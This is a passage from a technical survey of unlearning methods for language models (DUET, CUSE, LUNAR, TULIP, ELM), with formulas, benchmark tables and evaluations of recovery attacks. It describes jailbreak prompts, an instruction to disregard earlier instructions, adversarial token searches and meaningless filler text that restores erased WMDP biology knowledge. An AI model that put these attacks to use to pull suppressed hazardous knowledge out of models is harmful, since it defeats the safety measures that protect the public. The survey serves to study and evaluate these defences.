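Averaging changes the kind of ignorance the student learns. Suppose each of the 20 names leads the model to predict a different birthplace with a probability of 0.90 and "an unknown place" with a probability of 0.05. In the average, each town has a probability of only about 0.045, so "an unknown place" becomes the most likely continuation. Liu and colleagues found that replies like "I don't know" began to appear as they added names. Although the student had trained only on encyclopedia pages, it said that the information was unavailable in reply to more than 90% of questions about the forgotten people.

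A student trained on predictions averaged over several replacement names expresses ignorance more often than a model retrained without the data would. On TOFU, a benchmark of invented authors, a target built from one replacement name came closer to the retrained model than the average did. The retrained model's predictions are more sharply peaked than the average, because a model never trained on an author still makes specific guesses. Researchers therefore have to choose between a student that avoids making things up and one that resembles the retrained model.

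Liu and colleagues tested recovery with two jailbreak attacks and counted the result of whichever did more damage. Their method did well compared with the others, but they limit this conclusion to those two attacks. They left out celebrities because facts about very famous people are connected to too much else in the model, which would also have made Harry Potter a poor candidate.

### Moving an instruction into the weights

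An instruction to keep quiet about a subject is cheap and often works, but it fails as soon as somebody removes or overrides it. Prompt distillation puts its effect into the weights, by training a student to answer without the instruction as the original model answers with it:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[D\big(P_\theta(\cdot \mid x),\; P_0(\cdot \mid c, x)\big)\right]$$

Here $c$ is the instruction, $P_0$ is the original model, $P_\theta$ is the student and $D$ is some measure of the difference between their predictions.

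Liu and colleagues tested an early version of this approach as a comparison. They prompted the model to give no information about the people to be forgotten, then trained a student model on its replies, most of which amounted to "I don't know". The student withheld the facts well, but it also refused many unrelated questions, even though its training data included correct answers to such questions.

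DUET applies the idea more selectively. For Harry Potter, Zhong and colleagues tell the teacher to answer "as if you never knew about it". For WMDP, they tell it to refuse instead. In biology, it must not answer questions about dangerous pathogens, for safety reasons, and in computer security, it must give a stock refusal to every question in the field. Claude Sonnet 4 refined the wording until the prompted model did well at both forgetting and retention in trials.

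The training data contain questions but no answers. A small Llama model turned the novels into 100 questions, which come to 1,319 tokens, compared with about 1.44 million for the full text. The teacher reads the instruction and a question and computes logits for the first token of its answer. The student reads the question and learns to reproduce the highest of those logits:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{x} \sum_{i \in \mathrm{Top}K} \ell\big(g_\theta^i(x),\; g_0^i(c, x)\big)$$

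In this formula, $g^i$ is the logit of token $i$, and Top$K$ is the set of $K$ = 1,000 tokens with the highest teacher logits. The function ℓ is the Huber loss, which is quadratic for small differences and linear for large ones, so a few extreme logits can't dominate the loss.

Zhong and colleagues give two reasons for matching selected logits instead of the whole distribution. First, probabilities show only how confident the teacher is in one token relative to others, whereas raw logits may carry more information. Second, most tokens in the vocabulary have no real chance of starting the answer, so matching them adds noise and computation. Their test of different values gives some support to the second reason. The first column here is the overlap between the student's answers and the correct ones, measured by ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in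 the same order.

| Logits matched | Overlap on 500 Potter questions | Overlap on other questions | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.7 | 63.2 | 58.8 |
| 1,000 | 6.1 | 76.3 | 61.5 |
| 5,000 | 9.6 | 74.6 | 59.4 |

Matching one logit is enough to hide the answers, so the benefit of matching 1,000 is that the model retains more. Zhong and colleagues didn't match the whole vocabulary on the Potter questions. To argue against full matching, they cite a comparison that changed only the loss on retain data. Its results were inconsistent, with an overlap on Potter questions of 4.5 in one experiment and 28.3 in another.

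Selecting logits also means that if "Hermione" isn't among the teacher's top 1,000 tokens, the loss never directly lowers its logit. The name becomes less likely only if other tokens' logits rise or if changes to the shared weights happen to lower its own.

Matching only the first token works because it largely determines how the answer continues. An answer that begins with "Unfortunately" is unlikely to go on to name Harry's owl. When Zhong and colleagues matched every token of the teacher's answer instead, forgetting hardly changed but the MMLU score fell to 55.9.

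The teacher also keeps the Harry Potter instruction when it answers the 100 retain questions. It should still answer a question about geography normally, so one loss can cover both forgetting and retention, with no weight to tune between them. The student learns from the teacher which questions the instruction should affect, but it also copies any harm the instruction does to ordinary answers. Removing the instruction when the teacher answered the retain questions made little difference in practice. Overlap on other questions stayed at about 78, and MMLU fell by two points.

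### What DUET's scores can show

Zhong and colleagues ran the Harry Potter experiments on Llama 3.2 3B Instruct.

| Model | 100 Potter questions | 500 Potter questions | Other questions | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 32.1 | 40.0 | 84.3 | 61.5 |
| Original with the instruction | 2.2 | 4.5 | 80.1 | 61.5 |
| DUET | 4.3 | 6.0 | 78.3 | 61.5 |
| DUET, told not to answer Potter questions | 5.0 | 10.1 | 82.0 | 60.7 |
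| DUET, told not to answer any question | 15.7 | 25.6 | 50.5 | 60.9 |
| NPO with a retain loss | 28.9 | 33.6 | 80.3 | 59.5 |
| Training on written refusals | 31.0 | 37.8 | 75.3 | 60.5 |

DUET comes close to its teacher and keeps general ability almost intact. Its lead over training on written refusals is surprisingly large, since both methods aim at much the same behaviour. But the model trained on refusals still gives nearly all its old answers, so it has hardly learned to refuse, and the gap may reflect the training settings more than the value of using logits.

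On the 100 questions, telling the model not to answer did almost as well as telling it to act ignorant. An overlap score can't distinguish refusal from ignorance, because "I can't discuss that series" and "I don't know that series" both share few words with the right answer. After training, the student's top first tokens included "None" and "Unfortunately", which could begin either kind of reply.

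The effect was weaker on other models. Overlap on the 100 questions fell from 48.4 to 19.6 on Mistral 7B and from 30.0 to 14.2 on Qwen2.5 3B. Combining three teachers with differently worded instructions made DUET worse, although averaging had helped Liu and colleagues. Their 20 teachers gave conflicting facts, so the average was uncertain. DUET's three teachers all withheld the facts and differed mainly in how they began the reply.

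On WMDP, DUET lowered Zephyr-7B's accuracy from 63.7% to 29.4% in biology and from 43.7% to 26.6% in computer security. RMU lowered it to 31.9% and 26.9%. MMLU accuracy rose slightly under DUET, from 58.1% to about 60.6%. The low WMDP scores are ambiguous because DUET's teacher refuses to answer. WMDP scoring uses the logits of the first answer token, which is where DUET trains the model to refuse, so the training may have scrambled the ranking of the four answer letters without removing any knowledge of biology.

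In one of two recovery tests, Zhong and colleagues told the model to disregard earlier instructions. The prompted teacher's overlap on 500 questions rose from 4.5 to 37.6, while DUET's rose only from 6.0 to 7.3. This confirms that the behaviour no longer depends on the prompt, though that is expected when there is no instruction left to disregard.

In the other, harder test, Zhong and colleagues reworded the 100 Potter questions as academic or creative-writing requests, sampled ten answers to each and had a language model judge whether the answers revealed the information. The attack succeeded 35.6% of the time against DUET, compared with 39.8% for gradient ascent and 43.9% for SimNPO, a variant of NPO. The paper gives no figure for the original model, so it is hard to say how much DUET helped. Still, a model with an overlap score near zero revealed the answer in about a third of cases, so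 much of the knowledge must have survived. Zhong and colleagues themselves say it is difficult to tell a model that has forgotten from one that only refuses on the surface.

### Correcting the student's own answers

DUET's training doesn't require the student to generate text. Other methods train on text from a book or from the teacher, which may differ from what the student would generate, particularly as its behaviour changes. CUSE trains on the student's own answers, an approach called on-policy distillation.

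Ding and colleagues designed their method for models that read both images and text. Such a model may have to forget who a person is but still describe the coat in the photograph. In their preliminary analysis, only about 20% of the tokens in an answer depended strongly on the target, so they wanted to correct those tokens more than the rest.

The student first reads an image and a question and writes an answer. The teacher, a frozen copy of the original model, reads the same image, question and partial answer together with some extra context. At each token, training pulls the student's prediction toward the teacher's:

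$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{forget} \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t} \hat{w}_t\,\mathrm{KL}\big(P_0(\cdot \mid x, c_f, y_{<t})\,\|\,P_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big) + \lambda \sum_{retain} \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t} \mathrm{KL}\big(P_0(\cdot \mid x, c_r, y_{<t})\,\|\,P_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)$$

$y_{<t}$ is what the student has written so far, and $T$ is the length of its answer. In the forgetting branch, the context $c_f$ describes the question as a request for protected personal information. It includes an instruction not to confirm, guess or deny anything, and the only reply the teacher may give. In the retention branch, $c_r$ contains the correct answer and an instruction to restate it accurately. The probabilities still come from the original model, but the researchers largely decide its output, so this teacher imitates ignorance even less than DUET's does.

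Ding and colleagues set the weights $\hat{w}_t$ by replacing the face in the image, or the name in the question, and measuring how much less likely each token of the student's answer becomes under the original model. They give the most sensitive tokens a weight of three and insensitive tokens a weight of one, then rescale the weights to an average of one. In a five-token answer with one highly sensitive token and four insensitive ones, the sensitive token ends up with a weight of about 2.1 and the others with about 0.7.

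CUSE was tested on MLLMU-Bench, a set of invented personal profiles with portraits. The results below are for LLaVA-1.5-7B, with 5% of the profiles targeted for forgetting. ASRU, the strongest earlier method in the comparison, combines changes to activations with reinforcement learning.

| Training | Forget: multiple choice | Forget: ROUGE-L | Forget: fill in the blank | Retain: multiple choice |
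|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.2% | 0.645 | 54.0% | 60.7% |
| ASRU | 30.4% | 0.358 | 16.0% | 50.6% |
| CUSE on fixed answers | 57.0% | 0.372 | 48.0% | 60.3% |
| CUSE with equal weights | 24.0% | 0.192 | 18.0% | 59.7% |
| CUSE | 11.2% | 0.129 | 10.0% | 60.5% |

Using the student's own answers made the largest difference. With fixed answers, the model lost almost no accuracy on multiple-choice questions, even though its free-form answers changed considerably. The token weights also helped. Random weights did slightly worse than equal ones, so it matters which tokens get more weight.

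A score of 11.2% is too low to be explained by ignorance, because guessing would score higher on any question with eight or fewer options. The model probably declines to choose, and the test counts this as a wrong answer. This is consistent with a published example in which the trained model was asked about the profession of a wildlife biologist, apologised and said that it couldn't provide the information.

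Ding and colleagues tried to recover the answers with irrelevant opening sentences, paraphrases, jailbreak prompts and repeated sampling. Multiple-choice accuracy on the forget set stayed between 10.4% and 12.8%. This is good evidence that the model still refuses when people reword the question. None of these tests involved retraining the model or searching its activations for the profiles.

### A teacher that never saw the data

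Divergence Decoding is a useful contrast because its formula has the same shape as ELM's, but the ignorance in it comes from training. Merchant and Levy train two small models, $p$ with the unwanted data and $q$ without it, and use them to adjust the large model's prediction $P$:

$$\hat{Q}(v) \propto P(v \mid x_{<t}) \left(\frac{q(v \mid x_{<t})}{p(v \mid x_{<t})}\right)^{\alpha}$$

In this formula, $q$ and $p$ take the place of ELM's novice and expert prompts. The adjustment can run whenever the large model generates text, or a student can learn it by matching $\hat{Q}$ on the forget set, after which the small models are no longer needed.

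Merchant and Levy got their best results with an α of about 1.5, far below the η of 500 that Gandikota and colleagues use. This may be partly because Merchant and Levy wanted to match a retrained model, and found that a larger α makes the forgotten facts less likely than they are under that model. The gap would also make sense if the predictions after ELM's two prompts differ only slightly.

The method needs a small model that is ignorant of the concept being erased. Such a model is easy to get for TOFU, because its data is about fictional authors. It would be much harder for Harry Potter, because almost any pretrained model that could serve as $q$ has been trained on text about Hogwarts.

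To test whether the forgotten information could be recovered, Merchant and Levy sampled many answers to each TOFU question and checked whether any contained it. The distilled student leaked no more than a model retrained without the data. This comparison accounts for lucky guesses, unlike a raw success rate such as the one for DUET.

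## Targets set in the model's activations

The student models described so far learn to match next-token probabilities, but a model can also be trained to match target activations, which lead to those probabilities. *LLM Unlearning via Neural Activation Redirection* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) introduced one such method, LUNAR. It records a model's activations on questions the model already can't or won't answer, such as questions about invented countries. It then changes part of one layer so that questions from the forget set produce similar activations. If the later layers respond as they do to an unanswerable question, the model will reply that it can't answer.

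### From two averages to one direction

LUNAR builds on research into steering vectors. Researchers had found that they could change a model's behaviour using the difference between its average activations on two opposite groups of texts. Shen and colleagues suspected that the groups need not be opposites. For example, the difference between the average activations on questions about Harry Potter and on questions about an imaginary sport still gives a direction from one group to the other, even though the groups are not opposites.

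At a chosen layer, the original model reads the forget set $D_f$ and a reference set $D_{ref}$ of prompts that it can't or won't answer. The difference between the average activations is the unlearning vector:

$$r = \frac{1}{|D_{ref}|}\sum_{x \in D_{ref}} a(x) - \frac{1}{|D_f|}\sum_{x \in D_f} a(x)$$

The target is the old activation for a token from the retain set, and the old activation plus $r$ for a token from the forget set.

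Suppose each activation has only two numbers, and two Potter questions give (4, 1) and (4, 3), with an average of (4, 2). Two reference questions about imaginary sports give (0, 5) and (2, 7), with an average of (1, 6). The unlearning vector is then (−3, 4), and the targets for the Potter questions are (1, 5) and (1, 7). These targets have the same average as the reference activations, but still differ from each other exactly as the original Potter activations did.

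### Training a single matrix

Each layer of a language model contains a small network called an MLP. It expands the activation into a longer vector $h$, then multiplies $h$ by a matrix $W$, the down-projection, to return to the original length. The layer adds the result to the activation it received. Shifting the MLP's output by $r$ therefore shifts the activation by $r$, so LUNAR needs to change only $W$. In Llama 2 7B, this matrix has about 45 million entries, less than 1% of the model's weights.

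The loss is the squared distance between the activation $a_W(x)$ that the edited layer produces and the target $a'(x)$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert a_W(x) - a'(x) \rVert^2$$

One term covers both forgetting and retention, whereas RMU has a separate term for each. Because the output $hW$ is linear in $W$, minimising this loss is an ordinary least-squares problem with an exact solution. If the rows of $H$ are the vectors $h$ for all the training tokens, and the rows of $A$ are the MLP outputs wanted for them, then

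$$\hat{W} = (H^\top H + \lambda I)^{-1} H^\top A$$

Here λ is a small number that keeps the inverse stable. Inverting such a large matrix takes a lot of computation, so Shen and colleagues use gradient descent instead, which reaches the minimum of a problem like this if the steps are small enough. They estimate that LUNAR needs about a twentieth of the computation of the other methods, mainly because the full model processes the data only once.

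The solution has a very simple structure. Retain tokens need no change, and every forget token needs the same change $r$. If we leave out λ and subtract the original matrix $W_0$, we get

$$\hat{W} - W_0 = u\,r^\top, \qquad u = (H^\top H)^{-1}\sum_{forget} h$$

The edit therefore adds $(h \cdot u)\,r$ to a token's activation. Training brings $h \cdot u$ as close as possible to one on forget tokens and zero on retain tokens, so it acts as a detector for the forget set. The edit can only move every token's activation along the direction $r$.

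To continue the example, suppose a Potter token has $h$ = (2, 1) and a retain token has $h$ = (1, 1). The detector $u$ = (1, −1) gives one for the Potter token and zero for the retain token. The table adds two tokens that were not in the training data.

| Token | $h$ | Detector | Shift in activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| From a Potter question in the forget set | (2, 1) | 1 | (−3, 4) |
| From a question in the retain set | (1, 1) | 0 | (0, 0) |
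| From a reworded Potter question | (1.9, 1.1) | 0.8 | (−2.4, 3.2) |
| From a question about another fantasy series | (1.5, 1) | 0.5 | (−1.5, 2) |

The reworded question gets most of the shift, as it should, but the question about another series gets half of it. Training constrains the detector only on the tokens in the training examples, and Shen and colleagues use no more retain examples than forget examples.

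To choose the layer, they apply the shift, ask questions from the forget set, and turn each reply into a sentence embedding, a vector that represents its meaning. They compute its similarity $s_1$ to a list of replies they want, such as an apology for not having the information, and its similarity $s_2$ to replies that give the wrong reason for not answering, such as that the question is dangerous. They then pick the layer with the highest $s_1 - s_2$. They had also tried choosing the layer by the probability that a reply starts with "I", but this could lead to gibberish that repeated "I" many times.

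### Why the replies make sense

RMU's target is a random vector, which the later layers have never learned to handle. *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, an informal research note, describes the effect as flooding the model's activations with "junk". LUNAR's target is instead a region of activations that the model already uses, and that its later layers have learned to turn into a fluent statement that the model can't answer.

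This doesn't guarantee a sensible reply, because a shifted activation may match the reference set only on average, but LUNAR's published replies are coherent. Shen and colleagues tried to erase facts about a contract between two invented companies, then asked for its date. The LUNAR model replied that it couldn't determine the date and named both companies correctly. The NPO model gave a wrong date, and the RMU model wrote some digits and then repeated the word "name" among stray quotation marks.

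If both methods reached their targets exactly, LUNAR would also preserve more information than RMU. RMU would give all forget tokens the same activation, which would contain no information about the question at that layer. LUNAR shifts all their activations by the same amount, so the differences between them remain. This probably helps the model name the right companies, but it also means that the shift alone deletes nothing. If earlier layers have already computed the contract's date, the shifted activation still encodes it.

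### Unknown things and refused requests

Shen and colleagues tried two reference sets. One has 200 questions that GPT-4 wrote about things that don't exist, including one about the lifespan of a mythical creature from a place called "RYFUNOP". The other has harmful requests, on subjects such as fraud and harassment, that a safety-trained model refuses.

Questions about invented things, such as RYFUNOP, give LUNAR a target of not knowing. These reference activations cannot leak facts as a novice prompt can, because the model has no facts about RYFUNOP to suppress. But the model still has its facts about Harry Potter, and LUNAR only makes the activations for Potter questions more like those for RYFUNOP questions at one layer.

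Target activations taken from harmful requests represent declining to answer. The model may be able to answer such requests, so these activations reflect a decision to refuse rather than a lack of information. Training towards them can still produce claims of ignorance, because Shen and colleagues choose the layer partly by whether the resulting replies make such claims. When asked about an invented author's books, one LUNAR model combined a refusal with a claim of ignorance, replying that it couldn't provide the information because it had no access to the author's "personal information or literary works".

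The two targets gave almost the same results on common facts such as who wrote *Pride and Prejudice*. For each of five models, with either reference set, the answers to the forgotten questions shared no words with the correct ones. On the remaining questions, word overlap was between 0.86 and 0.996. Refused requests worked better as the reference set for knowledge that a model had learned in later fine-tuning, so the main results below probably used them.

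### Results on contracts and authors

PISTOL is a benchmark of 20 invented contracts with 20 questions about each. Shen and colleagues trained models on it, or on TOFU's invented authors, then tried to erase one contract or author. They measured ROUGE-1 recall, the share of words in the correct answer that also appear in the reply, and combined the results for the forget and retain sets into a deviation score:

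$$DS = 100\sqrt{R_{forget}^2 + (1 - R_{retain})^2}$$

A perfect score is zero. On Llama 2 7B, LUNAR had an overlap of 0.007 on the erased contract and 0.922 on the others, giving a score of 7.8. A separate control score, where higher is better, measures how similar the replies are to a set of polite statements that the information isn't available. The table also includes direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the model to prefer variations of "I don't know" to the correct answers.

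| Llama 2 7B | PISTOL deviation | PISTOL control | TOFU deviation | TOFU control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without the forget set | 34.1 | 0.355 | 31.7 | 0.429 |
| Gradient ascent | 52.4 | 0.353 | 40.7 | 0.456 |
| NPO | 39.8 | 0.352 | 33.4 | 0.509 |
| RMU | 58.6 | 0.351 | 64.8 | 0.429 |
| DPO | 22.8 | 0.524 | 15.2 | 0.515 |
| LUNAR | 7.8 | 0.677 | 14.9 | 0.608 |

LUNAR does best on every measure, though DPO's deviation score on TOFU is nearly as good. LUNAR also did far better than the others on PISTOL with Gemma 7B and Qwen2 7B, scoring 6.3 and 5.9 against DPO's 23.4 and 24.6. When Shen and colleagues erased a second contract from the already edited Llama 2 7B, LUNAR kept an overlap of 0.85 on the remaining contracts, compared with 0.57 for DPO and 0.42 for NPO.

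But these scores reward declining more than ignorance. The model trained without the forget set has no knowledge of it, yet its deviation score is more than four times LUNAR's. It has learned from the other contracts to give short, definite answers, so it guesses and gets about a third of the words right. Shen and colleagues defend their preference by pointing to the original chat model, which responds that it has no information about the contract. That preference is reasonable for a product that shouldn't invent facts, but the deviation score, like DUET's overlap scores, can't distinguish refusal from ignorance.

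Shen and colleagues choose LUNAR's layer by comparing replies with a list of desired ones, then measure control in almost the same way. This is another reason the control score favours LUNAR over the other methods, which don't get this advantage.

### Attempts to recover the answers

Shen and colleagues tested whether changing the model or the question would bring back the answers to the PISTOL questions. They skipped the edited layers in one test and reversed the shift in another. They also stored each weight in only four bits, since such coarse rounding can undo the small changes that other unlearning methods make. In the last test, they reworded the questions. The table gives the word overlap with the correct answers for a version of LUNAR that edits several layers.

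| Test | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 7B | Qwen2 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.007 | 0.070 | 0.060 | 0.012 | 0.183 |
| Layers skipped | 0.117 | 0.180 | 0.150 | 0.115 | 0.100 |
| Shift reversed | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.160 | 0.000 |
| 4-bit weights | 0.167 | 0.123 | 0.060 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Reworded questions | 0.019 | 0.031 | 0.036 | 0.025 | 0.032 |

All the scores are low, but several are lower than ignorance would explain. Some questions have only two possible answers, such as whether the customer or the seller pays for shipping, so a model that guessed would get some words right. An overlap of zero means the model either still declined to answer or wrote nonsense. After skipping layers, Llama 2 7B tried to answer, but some of its replies were garbled, including an interest rate written as a row of twos. These attacks may therefore have failed because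 they damaged the model or left the refusal in place.

Shen and colleagues suggest that reversing the shift fails because facts occupy very precise locations in the activations. Training never matches its targets perfectly, so moving the activations back slightly misses those locations. This would explain why one attack failed, but it also implies the facts are only slightly out of place.

In 2026, an outside researcher retested LUNAR on Llama 2 7B with PISTOL's contracts and recovered answers the model was supposed to have forgotten. After unlearning, the model answered about 5% of the questions correctly. One recovery method raised this to 60%, and another, which required the original model's weights, recovered all the answers. The researcher also found that the change to the weight matrix was close to a single direction, as the least-squares solution predicts.

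Even before any recovery, at least one of 16 sampled replies was correct for about 30% of the questions. Some of those correct replies may have been guesses, but guessing can't explain the full recovery, because the answers include randomly generated street addresses. Someone who has the original weights doesn't need to recover anything, but the result shows that LUNAR left the rest of the model able to produce the answers.

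The researcher notes three limitations. The contracts are synthetic, and a model may store them in a more concentrated form than real-world knowledge, which could make them easier to recover. The method that reached 60% needed a way to check whether an answer was right. The test also covered only the version of LUNAR that edits a single layer, and editing several might make recovery harder.

### One layer for every fact

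LUNAR edits the same layer for every question, even though a model may work out different answers at different depths. In *TULIP*, Kim, Shen and colleagues (2026) studied this with two copies of Llama 3.1 8B. They trained one copy on all of TOFU's invented authors and the other on all but 5% of them. Just before the second copy predicted a token in an answer about a missing author, they replaced its activation at one layer with the first copy's.

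On its own, the second copy predicted 61% of the answer tokens correctly, presumably because many of them follow from grammar or the question. With the borrowed activation, it predicted all of them correctly. The activation must therefore have contained the missing fact, and the later layers could turn it into a word without having learned the fact. The layer at which this began to work varied widely between tokens.

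This matters for LUNAR because a shift at a fixed layer can't stop an answer that has already formed by then. The shift can only make that answer harder for later layers to read. Kim and colleagues' method, TULIP, estimates where each answer token forms and trains the model to remove that token's direction from the activation there. Unlike LUNAR, TULIP doesn't specify what the model should express instead.

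They compared the methods by forget quality, the p-value of a statistical test of whether the edited model differs from one trained without the forget set. A higher value means the test found less evidence of a difference. The TOFU results are for Llama 3.1 8B and the PISTOL results for Llama 2 7B.

| Method | TOFU, 1% forgotten | TOFU, 5% | TOFU, 10% | PISTOL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.81 | 0.24 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
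| RMU | 0.54 | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| LUNAR | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| TULIP | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.80 |

LUNAR did better than NPO and RMU on the larger TOFU sets, but its result at 5% is unreliable, with a standard deviation of 0.41 over three runs. Part of its decline from 1% to 10% may be statistical, because the 10% set has 400 questions and the 1% set has only 40, and smaller differences can be detected with more data. LUNAR's best result relative to TULIP was on the smaller Llama 3.2 3B at 10%, where it scored 0.37 and TULIP scored 0.16. But in that test, its overlap on retained and general questions was only 0.76, compared with TULIP's 0.88.

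The PISTOL result looks very different from LUNAR's excellent deviation score on the same benchmark and model. The main reason is probably that Kim and colleagues compare LUNAR with a model that never saw the contract, whereas the deviation score is best when LUNAR gives as few correct words as possible. Poor tuning seems a less likely explanation, since LUNAR's first author, William Shen, is also an author of *TULIP*.

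### Whether outsiders can notice the edit

A refusal can reveal that someone tried to erase something. A model made to forget one of 20 contracts answers questions about the other 19 but apologises when asked about that one. A model trained without that contract would probably make up an answer in the same style as the rest. LUNAR's coherent admissions of ignorance may therefore make its edits easier to notice.

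Au, Kurmanji and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models*, tested whether an outsider could work out what a model had forgotten. The outsider could read the model's replies and had a list of questions that nobody had tried to erase, but had no access to the weights or the forget set. Au and colleagues tested DPO, NPO and LUNAR on three models and three benchmarks, including TOFU and PISTOL. They report identifying the forgotten person or pair of companies with 100% accuracy and reconstructing up to 95% of the forgotten questions.

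Unusual refusals would be a privacy problem even if the answers were gone from the model. Au and colleagues give the example of a clinical assistant that has unlearned a patient's connection to HIV treatment. An unusual refusal to discuss that patient and that treatment together would reveal the connection the hospital wanted to hide.

They also found that erasing the relation between two companies could make the model refuse questions about one of them and a third company. LUNAR would probably cause this kind of damage if its detector responded partly to a company's name, though other methods can cause it in other ways. The usual scores on the forget set didn't predict how easily an outsider could find the erased questions.

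The 95% figure is the best result, and the task would be harder in practice than on these benchmarks. PISTOL has only 24 companies and people, and the outsider starts with questions that name the candidates. A real assistant may know about millions of people and refuse questions for many unrelated reasons, so an outsider without a list of likely names would have much more to search through.

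## Whether the knowledge can be recovered from ELM models

After ELM training, Zephyr-7B answers WMDP's biology questions only slightly better than guessing, but the answers could still be in its weights. Gandikota and colleagues ran four more tests, and in each one the knowledge seemed to have been removed. Other researchers have since recovered most or all of the lost accuracy, in one case just by putting unrelated text before the questions.

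### The evidence for removal

Gandikota and colleagues trained linear probes to predict the answers to WMDP questions from each layer's activations. On the ELM model, the probes did little better than chance at every layer, in both biology and computer security. On a RepNoise model, they still recovered some of the answers, mainly in computer security, so the test could detect knowledge that a method had left behind. The ELM result makes it unlikely that the model computes the correct answer and then replaces it in its last few layers, at least on ordinary WMDP questions.

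They also measured the length (norm) of the activations on forget texts. In the RMU model, the lengths were unusual from the early layers to the end. In the ELM model, they were unusual in the early layers but returned to normal by the middle of the network. Gandikota and colleagues infer that ELM changes how the model first processes an erased subject but leaves its later text prediction intact. This may explain why ELM's text is more readable than RMU's. But activations of the same length can carry different information. For example, (3, 4) and (4, 3) both have a length of 5, yet later layers could turn one into "Hermione" and the other into "Sarah". Normal lengths therefore rule out the lasting disruption that RMU causes, but they don't show whether the knowledge is still in the model.

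The other two tests were attempts to recover the knowledge. GCG, the automatic search that Li and colleagues had used on RMU, looks for a string of tokens that makes a model begin its answer with a chosen sentence. It succeeded on the original models within 200 steps but failed on ELM models even after more than 5,000. A faster search called BEAST also failed. ELM models therefore resist two particular searches on the few questions tried. This is weaker evidence about whether the knowledge remains, because the opening of an answer need not contain any of it. Someone who has never read the novels can still write "Harry's two best friends are", so a good search should be able to make an ignorant model write those words too. If it can't, the model may just be hard to steer in this way.

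Finally, Gandikota and colleagues retrained the ELM model on the forget texts. Accuracy rose from 29.7% to 42.2% in biology and from 27.2% to 29.4% in computer security. Before erasure, the scores were 64.4% and 44.3%, so retraining restored about 36% of the lost accuracy in biology and 13% in computer security. They conclude that retraining can bring the knowledge back, but less easily than it might seem. They don't report the number of training steps or the learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the weights. The test therefore rules out easy recovery only under one unstated setting, and a different setting might have restored much more.

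Gandikota and colleagues acknowledge that ELM might create "a false sense of security" if a model keeps harmful knowledge that their tests don't detect. They also point out that they tested only knowledge expressed in English.

### Unrelated text before the question

In *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025) tested eight unlearning methods across three model families (Zephyr, Mistral and Llama 3). For ELM they used the models Gandikota and colleagues released, so poor retraining by outsiders can't explain the results. They asked WMDP's biology questions in their original form and in about 20 variations, including conversations, poems and translations.

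Jang and colleagues wanted to know whether unlearned models still contain answers that they don't give in the required format. A model could retain the knowledge that the answer is B but write a refusal instead of the letter, and an automatic marker would count it as wrong. They therefore scored each answer in two ways, by the token the model wrote and by comparing the logits of A, B, C and D regardless of what it wrote.

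Across the variations, about 90% of the answers from the ELM-trained Zephyr-7B were in the right format, and only about 30% of them were correct. Accuracy measured from the logits was almost the same, so formatting failures weren't masking knowledge in this model. The RMU model chose a letter only about 40% of the time, but about 40% of those answers were correct, which suggests that it retains some knowledge despite its low overall score.

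(The published figures for ELM on the unaltered questions are inconsistent. An overall accuracy of 18.3% would mean that only about 60% of the answers had the right format, but the same row gives 94%. A separate set of logit scores puts accuracy at 30.2%, close to Gandikota and colleagues' 29.7%, so the conclusion doesn't depend on the faulty row.)

The effect was very different when Jang and colleagues left the question in English but put several paragraphs of meaningless filler in front of it. With filler in one language other than English, the ELM model's accuracy rose to 57.3%, compared with 66.5% for the original Zephyr-7B. The table gives their separate logit scores for all four released ELM models and for RMU.

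| Model | No filler | English filler | Latin filler | Filler in a third language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELM, Zephyr-7B | 30.2% | 35.2% | 37.8% | 55.1% |
| ELM, Mistral-7B | 28.9% | 30.6% | 30.3% | 47.2% |
| ELM, Llama 3 8B Instruct | 33.0% | 39.6% | 35.8% | 53.7% |
| ELM, Llama 3 8B | 34.5% | 40.8% | 34.3% | 59.2% |
| RMU, Zephyr-7B | 30.7% | 31.4% | 34.2% | 30.1% |

The filler restored about half to three-quarters of the accuracy that ELM had removed, measured against the original models' scores in Gandikota and colleagues' experiments. I find this the most convincing evidence that ELM leaves knowledge in place. The filler contains no information about biology and nobody changed the weights, so the model can't have learned the answers during the test and must have had them in its weights already.

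Length alone doesn't explain the effect, because English filler also lengthens the prompt and helped much less. Jang and colleagues also tried translating the questions into the language of the successful filler, but this didn't help, and the ELM-trained Zephyr-7B scored about 29%. That low score is weak evidence of erasure in that language, because a small model trained mainly on English would probably find the translated questions harder even without unlearning.

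Gandikota and colleagues' warning about English was therefore justified, although it suggests a slightly different weakness, that the knowledge might survive in languages the forget set didn't cover. The knowledge came back for questions in English, the language ELM had trained on, once the text before the questions changed. Jang and colleagues suggest that unusual token patterns may disrupt the suppression that ELM learned, but they leave this for future work.

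### What a probe can and cannot rule out

Jang and colleagues also trained probes on the ELM model. The probes found little on plain questions, as in Gandikota and colleagues' tests, but could recover the answers when the successful filler came before the same questions.

The two results are compatible because a probe reads activations, and activations depend on both the weights and the input. Let $W$ be the weights of the ELM model, $x$ a plain question, $f$ the filler and $h$ the activation at some layer. Gandikota and colleagues tested whether a linear classifier could find the answer in

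$$h(x; W)$$

and Jang and colleagues also tested

$$h(f, x; W)$$

Both activations come from the same weights and the same question, and the filler contains no information about the answer. If the answer appears in the second activation, it must have come from the weights. Its absence from the first shows only that, when the model read $x$ alone, it either didn't retrieve the answer or didn't store it in a linearly readable form.

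Suppose an ELM model has been trained to forget Harry Potter and is asked about his best friends. If the edited early layers no longer recognise the subject, later layers never retrieve "Hermione", and a probe finds nothing at any depth. If an unfamiliar paragraph comes before the question, the edit might fail to take effect and the later layers would retrieve the name as before, which a probe on the plain question would not reveal.

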